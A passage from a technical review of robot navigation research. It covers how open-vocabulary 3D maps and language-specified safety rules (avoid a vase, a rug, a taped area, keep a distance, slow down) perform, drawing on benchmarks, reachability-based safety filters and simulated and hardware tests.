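|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptGraphs (GPT) | Replica | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| | ScanNet++ | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| | HM3D | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| OpenMask3D | Replica | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| | ScanNet++ | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| | HM3D | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| ConceptFusion | Replica | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
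| | ScanNet++ | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| | HM3D | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.57 |

Every method had a correct name in the top five for fewer than half of the points. Synonym scores ranged from 0.11, for a deliberately minimal pipeline on ScanNet++, to 0.47. The GPT variant of ConceptGraphs uses the same objects as the ordinary version, so comparing the two isolates the naming step. On HM3D, the GPT variant scored 0.45 and the ordinary version 0.27, with almost the same share of missing points. Kassab and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes an object's surroundings along with the object, while a short description is specific to the object. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model would probably give better names.

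Small differences in the table are weak evidence that one method is better than another. Ordinary ConceptGraphs had a synonym score of 0.41 on Replica, with a standard deviation of 0.14 across the eight scenes, so HOV-SG's 0.45 is not clearly better.

Allowing five guesses per object also raises the scores. If the software gave each object only its best label, the synonym scores would range from 0.05 to 0.37. A second measure in the benchmark covers the whole ranking. Correct names usually ranked fairly high, but only 5% to 21% of them were in the top places, where a perfect ranking would put them all. This matters because the owner uses one particular word. If the map ranks "flowerpot" first for an object and "vase" fortieth, it passes the top-five test because of "flowerpot", but a rule about the vase may still fail. Trying several synonyms would help, as it does with detectors.

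The scores can also hide failures on small objects, because they count points rather than objects. The benchmark thins the scene to roughly one point per 5-centimetre cell, so a sofa with 6 square metres of surface has about 2,400 points and a vase with 0.15 square metres has about 60. A map could have the wrong name for every vase in a house with almost no effect on its score.

The retrieval task is closer to what a safety rule requires. The software receives a query such as "polka dots duvet cover" and must return the matching object with an accurate 3D outline. Each scene has 200 to 1,500 queries. Mean average precision over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 ranged from 0.4% for the minimal pipeline on ScanNet++ to 11.5% for OpenMask3D on Replica. OpenMask3D had the advantage of a clean 3D model as input, but on the larger HM3D homes it scored 4.0%, behind ConceptGraphs at 5.1%.

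These scores are low partly because the map's outlines are loose, and a loose outline can still protect the vase. Lowering the IoU threshold to 0.25 raised HOV-SG's precision on Replica from 5.8% to 25.3%. However, for many queries no object in the map overlapped the right one even that much, so a robot that relied on the map would have no usable region to avoid.

Queries that mentioned a picture or pattern generally did better than plain names, probably because the room has several pillows but only one with a fisherman printed on it. An owner could use this by saying "the vase with the blue birds", if nothing else in the room has blue birds on it.

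### What each outcome does to a rule about a vase

What follows is reasoning from the benchmark's categories, since nobody has measured how often each one makes a robot break a rule.

Suppose a cushion has a vase printed on it, and the map stores an embedding closer to "vase" than to "cushion". A robot told to avoid vases then keeps away from a harmless cushion and loses some usable floor space. If the rule is "don't touch the cushions", the same error makes the robot miss the cushion. Depictions account for at most 3% of points, so this is a minor problem in ordinary rooms. It might matter more in a nursery, where a toy cat would also count as a depiction of a cat under the annotators' instructions.

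A lookalike label has similar effects. If the map labels a vase "jug", a query for "vase" may miss it, and if it labels a jug "vase", the robot avoids the jug. The software can miss fewer vases by also querying lookalike names such as "jug", which makes the robot avoid jugs unnecessarily but usually does little harm.

Clutter is far more common, and it can remove the vase from the forbidden region entirely. Say that the embedding of "vase" is (1, 0) and that of "table" is (0, 1), and that the map holds two clean views of the vase and six of the table it stands on. If the software merges them into one object, the running average is

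(2 × (1, 0) + 6 × (0, 1)) / 8 = (0.25, 0.75)

The merged object's similarity to "vase" is 0.32, down from 1, while its similarity to "table" is 0.95. Real embeddings are more complicated than this example, but the vase's score falls for the same reason. The drop is largest for small objects that the camera saw briefly. OpenLex3D's website reports that maps that merge outlines from separate images, such as ConceptGraphs and HOV-SG, tend to merge small segments.

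The rule for merging can make this more likely. Hellesylt and colleagues allow a merge if either segment shares enough of its points with the other, which is useful when the software has cut one object into pieces. Suppose a vase has 200 points, 180 of which also belong to a table of 5,000 points. The overlap is 0.9 of the vase's points and 0.036 of the table's, and one high value is enough. The two then stay separate only if a second check finds that they look different, which it might not for a white vase on a white table.

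Their system limits the damage by storing embeddings from different stretches of video separately instead of blending them into one. If one of those embeddings matches "vase" well, a query could still return the merged object. The robot would then avoid the whole table, which is inconvenient, but the region it avoids would include the vase.

Software can also make the opposite mistake and split one object into several. *Relationship-Aware Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph for Task Reasoning* (2026) notes that ConceptGraphs and HOV-SG can do this when an object's embedding varies with the viewpoint. If only the front half of the vase matches the query, the safety constraint won't protect the back half.

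Some maps merge objects of the same category to avoid counting one object twice. The mission planner in *Concurrent Semantic Search and Mission Execution for LTL Missions in Unknown Environments* (2026) merges same-category detections within 2.5 metres of each other. It counts a rule against approaching an object as violated when the robot comes within 0.75 metres of a mapped instance. Two vases at opposite ends of a two-metre sideboard would become one entry. If that entry has a single position, at least one vase is a metre or more from it, and the robot could knock that vase over without the planner registering a violation.

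If the vase is missing from the map, changing the words used to search for it will not help. The robot may still avoid hitting it, because most robots have a separate layer that steers around any solid obstacle. But that layer typically leaves a few centimetres of clearance, and the owner may have wanted a metre. The cause of missing points differs between methods. OpenMask3D has trouble with objects unlike those in its training categories, and the minimal pipeline, which segments by geometry alone, lost 38% of points to noisy depth on ScanNet++. A developer can also cause the problem by filtering objects out. *Relationship-Aware Hierarchical 3D Scene Graph for Task Reasoning* compared maps after discarding objects whose embeddings were close to background categories such as "wall", "floor" or "stairs". This is reasonable when comparing furniture, but on a robot the same filter would delete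 the stairs from a map needed for the rule "keep away from the stairs".

An incorrect label, such as "lamp" for the vase, has the same effect on the rule as a missing object. Incorrect labels are also the most common failure in most of the results. A person inspecting the map could see a hole where an object was missing, but would have to check the labels one at a time to find an incorrect one.

### Later maps

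Progress on the benchmark has been slow. *LEXI-SG* (Kassab, Gil and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that follows each object's outline through the images before placing it in 3D. Given the correct camera positions and depth, it had synonym scores of 0.42 on Replica, 0.40 on ScanNet++ and 0.41 on HM3D. The HM3D score is the best in the paper's comparison, though the comparison omits the GPT variant of ConceptGraphs, which had reached 0.45. The new system was missing 16% of the points on Replica and on HM3D. It finds objects with an image tagger and Grounding DINO, so anything they miss probably never enters the map.

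Hellesylt and colleagues reported 0.50 on Replica in September 2026, just above the earlier 0.47. Their system runs on board a four-legged robot at 7.5 updates per second. It did worse than *OVI-MAP* (2026) on most of the retrieval measures. OVI-MAP first works out the shapes of objects, then names them from a few selected views.

Other recent work tests whether each object is on the map and in the right place. In *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026), a robot's map included 35 of the 44 objects in a laboratory, and most of the missing ones were small or thin. In an office, the main problems were duplicates and vague names. For example, the map labeled a leather armchair a "dark chair", which would cause problems for a rule about leather furniture. In all the environments, the maps rarely included objects that didn't exist.

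*SpatialScout* (2026) had general-purpose models explore 3D scenes and report where objects were. In one example, Claude Opus 5.5 placed all 35 target objects, with an average error of 7 centimetres. GPT-6 Astra reported 65 of 80 objects across two scenes, with an average error of 14 centimetres for those it reported. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported all 40 objects in its example but was off by a metre on average. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate different failures, so the results don't rank the models. But they show that a model can report every object and still place them too inaccurately for a robot to avoid them. With a one-metre error, a robot told to stay half a metre from the vase could drive into it.

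### When the vase moves

OpenLex3D's scenes are static, but people move objects. *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026) observes that recent systems typically assume an object's points remain valid once they are in the map. If the owner moves the vase from the shelf to the floor, a robot using such a map keeps avoiding the empty shelf, and the vase is unprotected until the robot sees it again and adds a second entry.

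Deleting old entries fixes the first problem, but every deletion shrinks the forbidden region, so a mistaken one lets the robot drive where the vase still stands. Detectors often miss things, so failing to detect the vase on a second visit is poor grounds for deletion. Ray-casting provides better evidence. If the camera now measures the wall behind where the vase stood, its line of sight passes through that spot, which must be empty. Khronos, an earlier mapping system, checks for changes this way. The method would not work for something as flat as a rug.

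The newer system also removes individual wrong points from an object, and whole objects whose labels turn out to be inconsistent. In one case it mapped a plastic bag as a pillow and later deleted the pillow. This clearly helps a robot that has to fetch pillows, but for a safety rule it would be wiser to keep the area off limits until the robot has established what is there.

Some systems take into account which things tend to move. *DualMap* (2025) keeps a detailed map of everything and uses it to make a simpler map of things that usually stay put, such as beds and desks. It tracks movable objects by their relation to these anchors. This helps a robot search for a laptop, because it can try one desk after another. To avoid a vase last seen on a desk, the robot could keep away from the whole desk, but this fails if the vase is now on the floor.

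*Where Did I Leave My Glasses?* (2025) describes a robot that uses a language model to judge whether each category of object is usually static or often moved. The robot keeps a separate list of objects it has found missing, and on the command "Maintain the map!" it revisits the areas most likely to be out of date. A robot with a rule about vases could use the same estimates before driving through a room, slowing down or looking again where its information is old. The list of missing objects is also useful, because a vase missing from its shelf is probably elsewhere in the house, in a location the robot hasn't yet found.

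## Avoiding a gym area, a rug and caution tape: spoken rules for a ground robot

Santos and colleagues tested a complete system, from a stated rule to the robot's movement, whereas OpenLex3D tests only the map. They released the work in September 2024 and presented it at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in 2025. The robot starts with a SLAM map of walls and furniture, and a person can add a rule such as "avoid the floor mat and weights" while it drives. The software gives the current camera image and every command so far to OWLv2, which draws boxes around the objects it detects. The software then uses depth readings to project these boxes onto the floor, and combines them with the walls and furniture into a single forbidden region for the safety filter.

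### When it is too late to turn away

A robot can be well outside the forbidden region and still be unable to avoid it. Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, gives the example of a car that is several metres from a wall but going too fast to brake or steer away. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability finds all such states before the robot gets into one. Let g(s) be the distance from the robot's state s to the forbidden region, negative inside it. The method computes a value function:

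V(s) = max over actions, min over disturbances, of the smallest g along the path from s

The value V(s) is the closest the robot will come to the region if it makes the best possible moves while disturbances, such as slipping wheels, are as bad as the model allows. Where V(s) is zero or less, the robot isn't guaranteed to stay out.

Suppose a robot that can't steer is driving toward a rug at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 metre per second squared. It needs 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. From 2.5 metres away, it stops with half a metre to spare, so V = 0.5. From 1.5 metres away, it stops half a metre onto the rug, so V = −0.5, even though g is 1.5.

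For a robot that can steer, the software divides all combinations of position and heading into a grid and sets V equal to g in every cell. It then applies the same update over and over:

V_new(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions, min over disturbances, of V(s′) }

where s′ is the robot's state a moment later. If even the best action from a cell leads to a lower value, the cell's own value drops too. Low values spread outward from the forbidden region until nothing changes. The filter leaves the planner alone as long as V stays above a small positive threshold, which allows for delays. Below it, the filter takes the action that raises V fastest.

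The simulated robot sets its speed and turn rate directly, so it has no braking distance. But its minimum speed is 0.1 metres per second, so it can't stand still, and the model lets disturbances push it by another 0.1 metres per second along each axis. If it drives straight at a long edge and then turns away at its maximum rate of 1 radian per second, it moves about 0.26 metres closer to the edge during the turn. A robot a quarter of a metre from the mat can therefore be unsafe if it faces the mat but safe if it faces away.

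### Starting from the old answer

A new rule changes g, so the software must recompute V while the robot is moving. *An Efficient Reachability-Based Framework for Provably Safe Autonomous Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Bajcsy, Bansal and colleagues, 2019) reports how long this took for a similar robot model on a desktop computer. A full computation took 21 to 52 seconds on average, depending on the sensor and planner. A "warm start", which begins from the previous V instead of from g, took 4 to 26 seconds. Updating only the cells near the change took about one second.

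Santos and colleagues also use a warm start, since one rug changes only a small part of the floor plan. Herbert, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations*, proved that a warm start never gives a less cautious result than a fresh computation. If the forbidden region has only grown, as it does when someone adds a rule, the two results are the same. The time saved may be small. In that paper's example of a growing region, which used a very simple vehicle model, the warm start took 6.0 seconds and the standard method took 6.4. Santos and colleagues don't report how long their updates would take without a warm start, so some of their speed may come from running the computation on a graphics card.

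Discovering free space and adding a rule also differ in safety. Bajcsy and colleagues treat all unseen space as an obstacle, so new camera images can only enlarge the safe area. During an update, the old filter is too cautious, and the robot can keep using it. A spoken rule makes the safe area smaller, and the old filter doesn't protect the mat at all. The proof by Herbert and colleagues implies that half-finished values in this case are either correct or too high, so the robot gets full protection only when the computation has finished.

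Computing time is still a problem in 2026. Derajić says that recomputing the value function online for every newly observed environment takes too much computation, and instead trains neural networks in advance to supply it in real time. The networks learn only a nonnegative amount to subtract from g, so a network error can make the margin around a marked obstacle too small but can't make the inside of the obstacle look safe.

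### "Floormat and weights" or "exercise station"

In two simulated homes, Santos and colleagues tested how the wording of a rule changes the region it covers. One home has a workout area with a floor mat and barbells in the corner of a living room, and the other has an expensive rug in a hallway. The four commands for the gym began with "avoid the" and ended with "floormat and weights", "free weights area", "workout room" or "exercise station". The four for the rug began with "don't drive over the" and ended with "carpet", "expensive rug", "rug" or "rug in the hallway".

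With "floormat and weights", the inferred gym region had 0.83 times the area of the true one. With "exercise station", it had 4.04 times the area and covered most of the room. The rug's ratio stayed near 1 for all four wordings. Santos and colleagues conclude that vaguer commands produce larger regions, which is plausible, but two scenes aren't enough to separate vagueness from other differences. All four rug phrases name an object with a visible edge, while three of the gym phrases name a place, and people may disagree about where an exercise station ends. "Workout room" could reasonably mean the whole room, but the researchers compared every wording with the same true region, so they would count a detector that took this phrase literally as too cautious.

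In the gym, a vague phrase therefore mostly reduced the floor space available to the robot, whereas in the street-scene tests poor wording often made detectors miss the object entirely. The more precise phrase produced the region that was too small.

The ratio of 0.83 rules out containment. A region that contains the whole gym area must be at least as large as the gym area, so at least 17% of the true region was open to the robot. The open share is larger if some of the inferred region lay on ordinary floor. If r is the area ratio, the share of the true region that the robot has marked is

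covered share = IoU × (1 + r) / (1 + IoU)

For example, if r = 0.83 and the IoU is 0.5, the covered share is 0.61, which leaves 39% unprotected. By the same formula, if r = 1 and the IoU is 0.5, a third of the rug is unprotected.

IoU was low for both scenes. Santos and colleagues explain that the software keeps only pixels within a set distance of the robot, because distant pixels in a box often show free floor behind the object. The final region therefore tends to miss the far parts of the gym and the rug. This can explain only part of the rug's low IoU, because losing the far end alone would also have lowered the area ratio, which was near 1. The region must also have covered about as much bare floor as it missed rug, probably because the boxes were loose. The "exercise station" region was 4.04 times the gym's true area, so its IoU couldn't exceed 1 / 4.04 = 0.25 even if it covered the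 whole gym.

The missing parts may not have mattered much in these runs. The researchers measured the region at the end of each run, and some of the missing floor may have been in places the robot never approached. They report that the low IoU did not severely affect the robot's behaviour, which depends mostly on detecting things nearby. Relying on nearby detections is reasonable for a robot that keeps looking as it drives, but it does not guarantee that the detector will find the rest of the region in time.

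### Four ways to drive through the same room

Santos and colleagues compared four controllers to test whether the region keeps the robot off the mat and the rug. All used the same planner, which samples many possible paths and penalizes those that enter obstacles. Two used only the SLAM map, and two also used the region from OWLv2. One controller in each pair had a safety filter. The person gave the rule at the start, saying "avoid the free weights area" in the gym and "don't drive over the rug" in the hallway. The cost in the table is the robot's average distance from its goal during the run, so lower is better.

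| Controller | Gym: kept all rules | Gym: cost | Hallway: kept all rules | Hallway: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, SLAM map only | no | 1.83 | no | 3.39 |
| Planner and filter, SLAM map only | no | 1.95 | no | 3.40 |
| Planner with the spoken rule | no | collision | no | 3.19 |
| Planner and filter with the spoken rule | yes | 2.10 | yes | 4.06 |

The second row is expected, since the rug wasn't in that filter's region. The third row is more informative because that planner had the rug in its map and still failed. In the gym it couldn't find another path and collided. In the hallway it slowed down, then drove over the rug. This planner treats a forbidden region as a large penalty, which doesn't help if none of the sampled paths avoids the region. The filter computes a way out separately, and it had to take control for 24% of the gym run and 62% of the hallway run.

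The evidence is thin because it comes from two scenes, with one command each and the same start and goal throughout. Each scene has only a yes or no result, not a success rate over repeated runs. The comparison did not include either of the two commands with reported area ratios, so it can't show whether a ratio of 0.83 or 4.04 leads to a broken rule or a stuck robot. Feng and colleagues later tested the same perception method on more rules, with a different filter, and found that its oversized regions often kept the robot from its goal.

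### A rule that comes too late

In the gym, Santos and colleagues also gave the command "avoid the floor mat and weights" 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. Updating the value function took about 3 seconds. The filtered robot stayed off the mat when the command came at 6 or 9 seconds. The planner without a filter failed with the 9-second command because it slowed down but couldn't turn fast enough. At 12 seconds even the filtered robot entered the forbidden area, which the researchers attribute to the timing of the command. The filter could then only steer it out as quickly as possible, by which time the mat may already have been dirty.

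This would have happened even with perfect detection. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the simulated robot covers 3 metres during the update. It needs another 0.26 metres to turn, so the command has to arrive when the mat is at least 3.3 metres away, and farther if the detector is slow. The cutoff for distant pixels creates the same problem even when the command isn't late. If the software ignored everything beyond 3 metres, a robot at top speed would reach the mat just as the update finished.

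A simple remedy, which the researchers didn't test, is to slow the robot as soon as someone speaks. At the minimum speed of 0.1 metres per second, it would travel only 0.3 metres during the update. CORE avoids the long update because its filter uses the plain distance to the region, but it must wait for a vision-language model to propose the rule. Ravichandran and colleagues measured average delays of 2.2 to 26.6 seconds, depending on the model. In two of their 60 simulated runs, the model missed a hazard at a key moment and recognized it too late.

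### The area inside the tape

For the hardware test, Santos and colleagues used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot with a depth camera, and told it to "avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". The planner with only the SLAM map drove through the taped area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. The planner given the tape's location avoided the tape but hit a physical obstacle. With the filter, the robot avoided both and took 26.2 seconds, about 50% longer than the route through the tape. Counting this test, the full system kept its rules in all three scenes, but a system that succeeds only 37% of the time would also do so about one time in twenty.

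The caution tape rule differs from the rug rule because the detector detects the tape, but the robot must avoid the floor inside it, which may look like any other floor. A loose box is probably an advantage here. A box around a loop of tape also contains the pixels of the enclosed floor, so the projection marks at least part of the inside. A precise mask of the tape would give only a thin line, and the robot could drive in through any gap. Santos and colleagues recommend masks for future versions. Masks would help with the rug, but for the tape the software would need another step to fill in the enclosed area.

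CORE's rules combine an object with a spatial term. For the term "between", the software fills in the convex hull of the detected objects, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. Ravichandran and colleagues tested this type of rule with a line of traffic cones that closed off an area. The rule depends on the detector finding every cone. If four cones mark the corners of a square and the detector misses one, the hull of the other three is a triangle that covers only half of the square, leaving the other half open to the robot.

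### Calibrating the region

In the published version of their paper, Santos and colleagues call calibrating the detector's output "crucial for reliable constraint inference". They point to *Perceive With Confidence* (2024), which enlarges predicted boxes until they contain the real obstacles with a chosen probability. Dixit, Mei and colleagues, who developed the method, take a set of rooms, about 400 in their example, where they know the obstacles' true positions. For each room, they find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every obstacle from every sampled viewpoint. To cover the obstacles in 90% of new rooms, they choose a margin that was large enough in slightly more than 90% of the original rooms. The guarantee holds only if the new rooms come from the same distribution as the original ones.

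If the boxes from every view contain the whole obstacle, their overlap does too, so the robot can safely remove from the forbidden region any floor that at least one view shows to be clear. The region shrinks as the robot looks around. Santos and colleagues don't have this guarantee, and their forbidden region is a union of boxes, which can only grow.

Dixit and colleagues tested their method on chairs, where nobody disputes what the detector should find. Applying it to spoken rules would require collecting examples of rooms, the phrases people use in them, and the areas they mean. A margin calibrated on "rug" could be far too small for "floormat and weights", while an "exercise station" that already fills most of the room would need no margin.

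## Going beneath, keeping a distance, slowing down: rules that need more than an object's name

The system of Santos and colleagues turns every spoken rule into an area of floor that the robot must stay out of. This works for a rule about keeping off a rug, but "keep 0.25 m away from cars" also specifies a distance, and "move slowly near the bed" doesn't forbid any area. In November 2025, Feng and colleagues presented a system that handles both kinds of rule and compared it with the earlier system, which they call Safe-Lang.

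### Five fields

When someone states a rule, the language model GPT-4o fills in a template with five fields. Its prompt contains the template, a description of what the robot can do and a few worked examples. For "keep 0.25 m away from cars", the result would look roughly like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| type | spatial exclusion |
| obj | car |
| buffer | 0.25 |
| vel max | 1.5 |
| angular vel max | 1.0 |

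The last two values are the simulated robot's ordinary limits, in metres and radians per second, so here they change nothing.

The template has no field for height, although several of the rules are about going beneath things. The software projects the object's 3D points straight down onto the floor, so a tabletop becomes a filled rectangle and "don't go beneath the table" becomes the same rule as "avoid the table". Vaguer instructions also have to fit the template's five fields. "Be quiet around the bed" can only become a lower speed limit or a greater distance from the bed, which probably makes the robot quieter but won't stop it from beeping.

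Other templates have different gaps. *NORM-Nav* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has fields for the object, the side on which to pass it, the speed, and whether the robot may drive through it. The robot can obey "pass the car on the left" and "go through the curtain", but the template has no field for a distance such as 0.25 metres.

Seffo, Djuhera and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Do That!*, drop the template and have a language model write a short Python function that returns "true" for every forbidden point. This can describe shapes that a buffer can't, such as a security camera's field of view. But a homeowner can check the template's five fields much more easily than a page of trigonometry. Their system obeyed the rule in all ten runs of each of four simulated scenarios, but it took the objects' positions from the simulator's files, so the runs didn't test whether a detector would miss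 an object.

Feng and colleagues tested their parser on 12 instructions, five times each. GPT-4o produced a correct template in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked the user to clarify in the other eight, so it never produced a wrong template. This is a good result, but 12 instructions is a small sample, and repeating each one five times provides less evidence than testing 60 different instructions would. Even when the template is correct, the vision model can fail to find the object it names.

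### A rough mask and an exact one

The word in the object field goes to CLIPSeg, which Lüddecke and Ecker built by adding a small network to CLIP (*Image Segmentation Using Text and Image Prompts*, 2021). CLIPSeg divides a 352 by 352 pixel image into a grid of 22 by 22 patches and scores how well each pixel fits the text. Its outlines are coarse, and on PhraseCut, a dataset of phrases with the matching pixels marked, its masks had an IoU of about 0.55 with the correct ones. Lüddecke and Ecker warn that its output may be inconsistent from one video frame to the next, and they advise against using it in tasks depicting humans. None of the rules Feng and colleagues tested mentions people.

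Feng and colleagues get sharper outlines from Mask2Former, a model described in *Masked-attention Mask Transformer for Universal Image Segmentation* (Cheng, Misra and colleagues, 2021). It divides the image into objects and background areas such as grass, and labels each from the fixed list it was trained on, which for COCO has 133 categories. Feng and colleagues ignore the labels and keep each outline whose IoU with the CLIPSeg mask exceeds a threshold. They don't give the threshold's value.

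Suppose CLIPSeg's rough mask for "car" covers 12,000 pixels, including some of the driveway. Mask2Former's outline of the car has 10,000 pixels, 9,000 of them inside the rough mask, so the IoU is 9,000 / 13,000 = 0.69. The driveway has 40,000 pixels, 2,500 of them inside the rough mask, so its IoU is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the software keeps the car and drops the driveway, and the robot can use the part of the driveway that the rough mask would have blocked.

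If CLIPSeg misses the car, however, Mask2Former's outlines have nothing to overlap, so the software drops them all. The rule then doesn't cover the car, even if Mask2Former outlined it perfectly and labelled it "car". Both models have to succeed, so if each finds 90% of objects and their misses are independent, the pair finds 81%. For things on Mask2Former's list, the software could use the discarded label as a backup, but this would cause more false alarms.

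The overlap test can also drop objects that both models found. CLIPSeg produces one mask for all the chairs in view, while Mask2Former outlines each chair separately. With four chairs of equal size, no single chair can have an IoU above 0.25 with the combined mask, so a threshold of 0.5 would remove all four. A small, distant chair next to a large, near one could be removed for the same reason. Feng and colleagues may avoid this by splitting the combined mask into pieces first, though they don't mention such a step. A safer test would measure the share of each outline that lies inside the combined mask, which is close to 1 for every chair.

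SAM 3, which Carion and colleagues released in the same month, is a single model that turns a noun phrase into separate masks without fusion. It can still miss an object when its presence score is too low.

The software uses depth readings to turn the pixels inside each kept outline into 3D points, then adds those points to a record of the object. The record is a grid of small cubes that each store the distance to the nearest surface. It persists, so the robot can still avoid a car it has driven past. Each rule has its own record and its own projection onto the floor.

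### Distance and speed in one filter

For the car rule, the safety margin is the robot's distance from the car's outline on the floor, minus the buffer:

margin = d − 0.25

The model treats the robot as a point, but the robot's base has a radius of 0.25 metres. The simpler of the two filters that Feng and colleagues tested therefore takes over when the predicted margin falls to 0.25 instead of zero. This keeps the robot's centre 0.5 metres from the car and its edge 0.25 metres away, as the speaker wanted. In CORE, Ravichandran and colleagues instead widen a hazard by enlarging its mask in the image, so the width added on the floor grows with the object's distance from the camera. With a focal length of 552 pixels, 50 extra pixels would add 0.18 metres around an object 2 metres away and 0.54 metres around one 6 metres away.

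A speed rule tied to a place is satisfied if the robot is either far enough away or slow enough. With the buffer applied to the distance, the margin is

margin = max(d − buffer, v_max − v)

If the limit is 0.5 metres per second within 1 metre of the bed, a robot 3 metres away at full speed has a margin of max(2, −1) = 2. Half a metre from the bed, a robot moving at 0.3 metres per second has a margin of 0.2. At 1 metre per second its margin is −0.5, so it breaks the rule. The formula suits beds and carpets, but it isn't enough for "be extra careful near stairs" because it would let a robot drive slowly off the top step. That rule also needs an exclusion zone.

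When a rule combines distance and speed, the threshold of 0.25 that allows for the robot's body also applies to the speed margin. The filter would therefore intervene near the bed at 0.25 metres per second, half the stated limit. This is cautious, but it makes the robot slower than the rule requires. Feng and colleagues found that their second filter, which looks for the permitted action closest to the planned one, gave smoother speeds on these rules. It took an average of 10 milliseconds per step, compared with 2 for the simpler filter.

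Both filters look ahead by simulating 50 action sequences and refining the best of them. The simulated robot can stop from 1.5 metres per second in under 0.4 metres, so a short look-ahead is usually enough. Looking ahead also lets the robot slow down before it reaches the bed. Huo and colleagues instead set the speed limit from the patch of floor the robot is on, so their robot starts braking only once it is inside the slow zone.

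Feng and colleagues state that their method does not formally guarantee that the robot will stay safe indefinitely. A danger may lie just beyond the look-ahead, or the random samples may not include the one sequence that avoids it. They also assume the robot moves exactly as their model predicts.

### The simulated homes and gardens

Feng and colleagues ran their main tests in Habitat 3.0, a simulator with realistic indoor and outdoor scenes. They tested 22 rules or combinations of rules, with five trials for each. The robot received the rule at the start and had 35 seconds to reach its goal. Its simulated sensors were free of noise, and it always had access to its exact position.

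One comparison system, Safe-Geom, avoids solid obstacles and ignores the rule. The other, Safe-Lang, keeps its OWLv2 boxes but uses the new sampling-based filter instead of its original one, so its results mainly reflect its perception. It can't express distances or speed limits. The table's two timeout columns are for the new system. A perception timeout means an oversized forbidden region kept the robot from its goal, and a filter timeout means the filter kept overriding the planner although a route existed.

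| Type of rule | Trials | New system: rule kept | Perception timeouts | Filter timeouts | Safe-Lang: rule kept | Safe-Geom: rule kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion zone ("avoid rugs") | 20 | 100% | 5% | 5% | 70% | 25% |
| Beneath ("avoid going beneath ladders") | 25 | 100% | 0% | 8% | 96% | 80% |
| Distance ("stay away from chairs") | 10 | 100% | 10% | 10% | – | 0% |
| Speed ("move slowly on the carpet") | 30 | 93% | 3% | 0% | – | 17% |
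| Hybrid ("avoid table", "move slowly on carpet") | 15 | 93% | 13% | 7% | – | 33% |
| Intent ("fruits can fall from the trees") | 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% | – | 0% |

In 110 trials, the new system broke a rule three times, all in the speed and hybrid groups. It also timed out 14 times, and perception and the filter each caused half of those timeouts. The success rate was lowest for the intent rules, where the robot reached its goal without breaking the rule in 60% of trials.

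The perfect score for "beneath" is only modest evidence, because Safe-Geom kept those rules in 80% of trials without being given them. Its route often didn't lead under anything. The exclusion zones and distance rules are a better test, since a robot that ignored them usually broke them, but the samples are small. A system that breaks its rule one time in eight would complete 20 trials without a violation about 7% of the time, and five trials of one rule in one scene are likely to share the same detection problem.

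Safe-Lang did surprisingly well on "beneath", mostly by accident. It does not represent the relation, but projecting a box around a table onto the floor also blocks the space below the tabletop. The boxes were often too wide, and 16% of the "beneath" trials ended in a perception timeout. In one garden, the region for a tree also covered the safe routes around it.

In the exclusion-zone tests, Safe-Lang's regions were so wide that the robot timed out in nine of 20 trials (45%), compared with 5% for the new system. Safe-Lang also broke the rule in 30% of trials, failing to protect the object. Feng and colleagues attribute the large regions to the boxes but don't explain the violations, which missed or late detections could have caused. If the robot kept the rule in all nine trials that timed out, it both kept the rule and reached the goal in only five of the 20.

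### Robot freezing

Feng and colleagues call the first kind of failure "robot freezing", a term from research on crowds. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) describes a planner that, in a complex enough environment, classifies every path forward as unsafe and stops, although a usable path typically exists. One cause, according to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), is that the planner predicts too cautiously where each person might go, and the predictions together block all movement.

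An oversized mask can also block a robot's path among furniture. Suppose a plant leaves 1.1 metres of free floor in a hallway and the robot is half a metre wide. If the forbidden region extends 0.7 metres beyond the plant, only 0.4 metres remain and the robot cannot get past.

Better outlines solve this problem in the hallway, but they may not in a crowd. Trautman found that more accurate predictions of individual pedestrians did little to prevent freezing, because people get through crowds by making room for each other and the planner didn't model this. An accurate outline is all the robot needs for chairs, since they don't make room for it. But a rule such as "keep a metre away from people" could freeze a robot in a busy corridor even if every outline were perfect.

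Timeouts and violations need separate counts. A robot that never moves keeps every rule in the table, so a high share of rules kept does not show that the robot is useful. A single success rate does not distinguish a robot that stopped short of the rug from one that drove over it. Separate counts also show the tradeoff in trimming the masks, which reduces timeouts but makes violations more likely.

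Sometimes a robot should stop because every route to its goal would break a rule. Seffo and colleagues test this in two of their four scenarios, where they count a run as successful if the planner reports that no path exists. Their planner searches a grid until it has ruled out every route, which works reliably only if the forbidden region has no gaps. When they represented the camera's field of view with 100 sample points instead of 1,000, the success rate in the camera scenario fell from 100% to zero. If the robot reports that no route exists, instead of just running out of time, its owner can relax the rule or move the furniture.

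### The standing desk

For the hardware test, Feng and colleagues put a TurtleBot 2, a small wheeled robot, in a cluttered office and told it, "Don't go under the standing desk." Safe-Geom took the shortcut under the desk. Safe-Lang marked too much of the floor as off-limits and timed out. The new system went around the desk and reached its goal.

This is one rule in one room, but sensing was much harder there than in the simulator. Reflective monitor screens disturbed the depth readings, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifted. Feng and colleagues list drift, ambiguous instructions and missed detections among the causes of wrong forbidden regions. The robot can still avoid a desk that it has mapped in the wrong place if the error is small compared with the space around the desk. But under the rule "keep 0.25 m away from cars", a drift of 0.25 m could use up the entire buffer.

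## Fragile objects: rules about a property rather than a kind of thing

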